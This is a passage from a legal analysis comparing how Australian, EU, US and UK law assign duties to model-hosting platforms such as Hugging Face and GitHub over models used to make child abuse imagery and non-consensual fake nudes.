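Many other online services must first assess how likely people are to use them for illegal content. The result puts the service in one of three tiers, which determines its duties. Model platforms skip this initial assessment because the standard already gives them a fixed list of duties, but they must assess the risk before making a material change that would increase it. If Hugging Face launched Spaces today, it would probably have to assess the risk first.

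After public consultation, eSafety also dropped five duties that its draft had placed on model platforms. The platforms would have had to maintain set levels of safety staff and supervision, invest in better safety tools, assess which design features could reduce the risk, keep procedures for answering eSafety and passing on unresolved complaints, and tell users about the regulator. eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) cites feedback that some of the draft's obligations were "disproportionate and infeasible".

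That reasonably describes some of these duties for a volunteer-run archive, but it is much less convincing for a large company, which could surely consider whether changing its search page or filtering its demos would reduce abuse.

Another change narrowed what eSafety can ask platforms to report. Under the draft, it could have asked a platform how many of its models people might foreseeably use to generate child abuse or terrorist material. Under the final version, it can ask only how many models the platform has found in breach of its terms. eSafety accepted that platforms couldn't feasibly identify every model with foreseeable misuse. The count in the draft would also have been almost meaningless, since it would have included nearly every capable image model. But a platform that never looks for breaches can now truthfully report a number close to zero.

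The standard is also lenient about platforms that run models for their visitors. A service that lets people generate pictures with a model normally counts as a "high impact generative AI" service if it could produce child abuse images or certain other restricted material, unless its controls make that risk immaterial. Such a service must employ enough safety staff, look for known child abuse material where feasible, and invest in safety tools. A note to the definition exempts model distribution platforms, even if visitors can run the models there. Hugging Face therefore avoids these heavier duties for Spaces, although its own computers generate the pictures. Someone who builds a Space might still count as the provider of a high impact service, but that person may be anonymous and is unlikely to have any staff.

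In September 2025, eSafety applied the heavier category to a company that ran nudifiers (*Formal Warning*, 2025). eSafety later reported that three of the company's services had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company withdrew them from the country after the warning. eSafety did not publish figures on where those visitors went next.

Developers of the original models have the fewest duties. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) puts them in the lowest risk tier. eSafety chose to limit their obligations while the industry was still developing and the government was considering broader rules. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, however, assigned developers the most responsibility.

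### Is GitHub a model distribution platform?

GitHub disagreed with eSafety about whether the standard's definition covered it. In May 2025, in emails eSafety has since released, the regulator told GitHub that it was a model distribution platform and that its terms probably did not comply with section 13(3). eSafety also questioned GitHub's compliance with section 15(4). Research indicated that people had used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early open image model, to make child abuse images, and eSafety understood that the same or substantially the same model was available on GitHub.

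GitHub replied that distributing models was not one of its purposes. It blocks ordinary files over 100 MiB, while machine learning models typically take up several gigabytes. A separate feature raises the limit to between 2 and 5 GiB, depending on the account, but GitHub wrote that few people use it. It also said that it sometimes hosts code and documentation for models, often with links to weights stored elsewhere, but that the overwhelming majority of its content is unrelated to AI.

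In June, eSafety answered that distributing models need only be "a" purpose of the service, not its main one. It thought GitHub Models, a feature that gives developers access to a selection of models, was enough to meet this condition. It pointed out that users could upload a model by splitting it into several files or using the feature for large files. eSafety also thought it irrelevant that GitHub was "ill-suited" to sharing models, because GitHub still allowed it. It added that supporting code, scripts and documentation also count as models under the standard.

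GitHub objected that GitHub Models was separate from its main platform. The company chooses the models offered there, other companies host them, users cannot upload their own, and nobody can turn off the content filters. Users can upload files to the main platform, but GitHub does not run models there, so it could not detect their misuse. GitHub also argued that it easily met the requirements for a social media service, since developers can post code, follow one another and join discussions. The standard could then have ceased to apply to GitHub at all, because a different Australian code covers social media.

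eSafety has the better argument on uploads. Many LoRAs are smaller than 100 MiB, and a full copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits within the limits for large files. GitHub has a reasonable point about purpose, because eSafety took one condition from GitHub Models and the other from the main platform. If these are separate services, GitHub Models doesn't meet the definition, and the main platform meets it only if distributing models is one of its own purposes.

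Counting supporting code as a model would settle this in eSafety's favour, but it stretches the definition so far that a site where users share ten-line scripts for loading somebody else's model would count as a model distribution platform. eSafety could have argued more simply that well-known projects such as InsightFace openly use GitHub to publish trained models.

GitHub's inability to see misuse is a weaker objection. Section 15(4) requires it to act once it is aware of misuse, not to monitor what people do with downloads, and eSafety had just told it about Stable Diffusion 1.5. GitHub could have replied that the section concerns misuse by an account holder or by a user in Australia, which research on misuse elsewhere doesn't establish. eSafety's example also raises a practical problem, because somebody has probably misused almost every popular image model. A platform that restricted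 each one after the first credible report would soon have few left unrestricted.

The released emails end without an agreement, and eSafety does not appear to have announced a decision since. GitHub's policy on synthetic media bans projects designed for or promoting child abuse material or violent extremist propaganda. It doesn't oblige everyone else who uploads a model to reduce the risk of such misuse, which section 13(3) requires.

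### Hugging Face changes its terms

Hugging Face was more cooperative. In November 2025, eSafety announced that the company had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. Australians had downloaded models from platforms like Hugging Face and used them to make sexual material showing children, including real children and survivors of abuse. eSafety said the new clause on minimising this risk binds all account holders, although ConductAtlas' archive labels it as applying to Australian users. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), which contains briefings for Senate hearings, lists the change among the results of the regulator's work.

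eSafety called hosting platforms "gatekeepers", like app stores. The comparison is right about their influence but too generous about their checks, since Apple reviews apps before listing them and Hugging Face publishes most models without any human review.

If Hugging Face fails to enforce its new terms, a court can fine it. When eSafety made the announcement, the maximum fine for a company was 150,000 penalty units of A$330 each, or A$49.5 million per contravention. eSafety usually starts with informal requests or warnings, and it took almost no enforcement action during the standard's first six months. No model platform seems to have paid a penalty under the standard so far.

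It is unclear how much the new terms have achieved. AI Forensics' July 2026 audit found roughly 50 sexual requests concerning minors. These may have come from outside Australia, so they don't show that Hugging Face broke Australian law, but people were evidently still looking for such tools on the platform. The clause won't deter an uploader who never reads it. It mainly lets moderators remove a risky model because the uploader did nothing to make it safer, without having to prove intent.

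A bigger limitation is that sections 13(3) and 15(4) don't cover fake nudes of adults. A second set of rules, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), covers pornography and other material unsuitable for children, and uses the same definition of a model distribution platform. The platform must tell its customers to obey Australian content laws, act when it learns of breaches, and provide a way to contact it. eSafety said the codes in this second round would start on March 9, 2026. These codes aim to keep children from seeing pornography, so they do little to help women whose faces have been put into it.

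The newer Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act 2026 lets the Commissioner order the removal or blocking of websites and apps "predominantly designed or used" to generate fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. Hugging Face as a whole doesn't fit that description, but a single Space that generates fake nudes might, if the Commissioner treats it as a separate app.

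The Act also raises the penalties for ignoring removal notices. iTnews' *Gov to give eSafety Commissioner stronger powers* reported a government plan to double the potential penalties for technology firms. The bill also contained a general duty of care and risk assessments, according to the contents of the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's inquiry report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). If these apply to model platforms, the platforms may have to make the kind of assessment that the 2024 standard did not require of them.

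### The European ban on nudifiers

The European Union put its ban on nudifiers in the AI Act, which mostly regulates the companies that offer AI systems. Two additions to the Act's list of prohibited practices, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb), have applied since December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

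Adequate safeguards matter because many tools that can undress people in pictures have other purposes. A site that advertises fake nudes breaks the ban because making them is its purpose, but a company that offers a general image editor can also break it by not taking adequate measures to stop the editor from making such pictures. The fashion shop's editor in the earlier example can stay on the market if it has a good filter, though people will argue about how good the filter has to be.

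The Act places most of its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Someone who tunes an open model and offers it on a page for undressing people in images is the provider of that system, even if another company did nearly all the training. If they removed the original model's safeguards, they can hardly cite those safeguards in their defence. The company that released the original model doesn't become the provider of the new system just because that system uses its weights.

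Hugging Face usually isn't the provider either. It did not develop the stranger's Space, which appears under the stranger's account name. The Act also distinguishes a model from an AI system, which needs additional parts such as a user interface. A working Space is clearly a system, but a downloadable LoRA is hard to describe as one, so the case for treating Hugging Face as the provider is even weaker for the LoRA. Hugging Face arguably helps put the Space into service by supplying the computer and listing it in a public gallery, but it still didn't develop it. It would be the provider of a demo that its own staff built and published.

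The Act exempts much free and open source software, but the exemption doesn't extend to prohibited practices. Hobbyists may still not be covered, because the Act's rules on marketing apply to commercial activity and it generally doesn't regulate individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. A man who gives away an undressing tool and a schoolboy who uses it could both fall outside the Act, which would leave them to the criminal law.

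The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the new bans until January 8, 2027, so its interpretation could still change. Even the final guidelines won't bind the courts.

Enforcement is mostly up to national authorities, which can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Countries were supposed to appoint these authorities by August 2, 2025, and several missed the deadline. Mantzarlis found nine of the biggest nudifier sites still online on the day the ban took effect. That is too early to call the ban a failure, but people who run sites anonymously from outside Europe have little reason to fear fines from authorities that can't identify them.

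### Notices under the Digital Services Act

A separate European law, the Digital Services Act, regulates hosts directly. A host isn't liable for illegal content stored by a user if the host doesn't know about it. Once the host knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it, or it loses this protection. Hosts must let anyone report content electronically. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. Governments can't require hosts to monitor everything users upload.

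Under this system, a woman who finds a model that generates sexual images of her should send a precise link and explain why the model is unlawful. The explanation can be difficult because the Act defines illegal content broadly, as information that breaks the law in itself or in relation to an activity, but leaves other laws to determine what is unlawful. A fake nude is also easier to judge than the file used to make it. Privacy law may help her challenge a LoRA, since somebody made it from photographs of her face, but a moderator could reasonably hesitate over that claim.

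The nudifier ban should make some of these reports easier to judge. If the operator of a Space offers a prohibited AI system, the Space is arguably illegal content. A good report would then give Hugging Face a strong reason to take it down, even though the ban is addressed to the operator. AI Forensics' automatic test could supply the evidence.

The Digital Services Act imposes much heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the risks their design creates, including risks from their recommendations. Hugging Face appears to be below this threshold because it has 18 million individual users worldwide, although the law counts visitors as well as account holders. Smaller platforms answer mainly to the country where they are established, and national enforcement has also been uneven. In May 2025, the Commission took five countries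 to court for failing to appoint a national coordinator or give it the necessary powers.

### The United States

American law protects hosts more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A person harmed by a stranger's LoRA would therefore find it hard to win damages from the platform that stored it, even if the platform had ignored her complaints. Section 230 doesn't prevent federal criminal prosecutions.

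Section 230 less clearly protects a platform that runs the model. The law does not cover information that a service helps to create or develop, and a picture made in a Space did not exist until Hugging Face's computers generated it. The company could answer that it contributed only processing power, because the operator supplied the program and the visitor supplied the photograph. No court seems to have settled this. Even if the victim won that argument, she would need a legal ground to hold the platform liable, and decisions such as *Cox v. Sony* have made it harder to win claims that a platform assisted someone else's wrongdoing.

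The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or fake intimate images without consent. It also gives victims a quicker remedy than a lawsuit. Since May 19, 2026, services that mainly provide a forum for user content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

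The Act's removal duty covers pictures but not the models that generate them. If someone uploads a LoRA of a real woman with three explicit sample images, she can demand the removal of the images. The Act doesn't require the platform to remove the LoRA, which can produce three more in a minute. The Act also has no effect on a Space that returns a fake nude privately to the visitor who asked for it, because there may be nothing on the site for the victim to report.

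California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, goes further. It allows lawsuits against people who knowingly or recklessly help others make or share sexual deepfakes. It also covers companies that keep a "deepfake pornography service" running. A company that receives evidence that it is supplying such a service, and doesn't stop within 30 days, is presumed to be acting knowingly. This provision might apply to a company that supplies computing to a nudifier Space, but probably not to one that hosts a general editor, because the law covers only services whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes. A platform would also argue that Section 230 overrides the state law.

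### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites where users share content to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it, and remove it once they are aware of it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act defines content to include data of any description, so a model file should count.

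However, the file is illegal content only if it amounts to a criminal offence, and the established offences mostly concern images. Sharing a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024, and creating one since February 2026. Neither offence covers simply storing a general model that could produce such an image.

The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for people who make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for generating child sexual abuse images. In December 2025 the government promised to ban tools for undressing adults in images as well. Offences like these would cover a LoRA that someone has trained for abuse but not the general image model it works with. They also affect platforms indirectly, since a file that it is a crime to supply could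 be illegal content under the Online Safety Act.

### What triggers a duty

These laws rely on different facts to decide when someone has to act.

| Law | Main trigger | Effect on a model platform |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's 2024 standard | The category of service, then knowledge of misuse | Must set terms for uploaders and act on models used for child abuse or terrorist material |
| EU nudifier ban | The system's purpose, or a lack of safeguards | Mostly affects whoever offers the system |
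| EU Digital Services Act | Knowledge, often from a report | Must remove or block illegal content |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | A valid request from the person shown | Must remove the image within 48 hours, but not the model |
| California's AB 621 | Knowing or reckless help, including to a service made for sexual deepfakes | May have to stop supporting that service |
| UK Online Safety Act | The category of service, then risk and knowledge | Must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and remove it |

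Suppose someone uploads a LoRA of an adult teacher to Hugging Face and puts her name and the word "nude" in the filename. The Australian standard's special duties for models don't apply, because she isn't a child. The EU ban probably doesn't cover the file by itself, though she can report it under the Digital Services Act. In the United States, she can get any fake nudes on the page removed, but federal law doesn't give her a clear right to have the LoRA taken down. Hugging Face's policy, which bans sexual content made without consent, protects her better than most of these laws.

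If the same man instead builds a free Space that makes fake nude pictures of anyone, the EU ban fits much better, although he may claim that his activity isn't commercial. Australia's new blocking powers and California's law may also apply. The TAKE IT DOWN Act still helps only after someone publishes a picture.

Each trigger has a weakness. Rules for a category of service let companies know in advance what to do, but can lead to disputes like GitHub's over who belongs in it. A purpose test works well for a file called "undress" but not for a general editor, so the EU also requires safeguards. A knowledge requirement protects platforms from blame for files they haven't seen, but if platforms learn about files only from reports, victims have to search for them.

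A platform does not clearly become responsible under any of these laws by running a model on its own computers, although that is when it has the most control. Courts might hold Hugging Face responsible by treating it as the provider of a Space under the AI Act, or as a co-creator of the resulting picture under Section 230. Australia could make such platforms responsible more simply, by deleting the note that exempts model distribution platforms from the rules for services that generate images.
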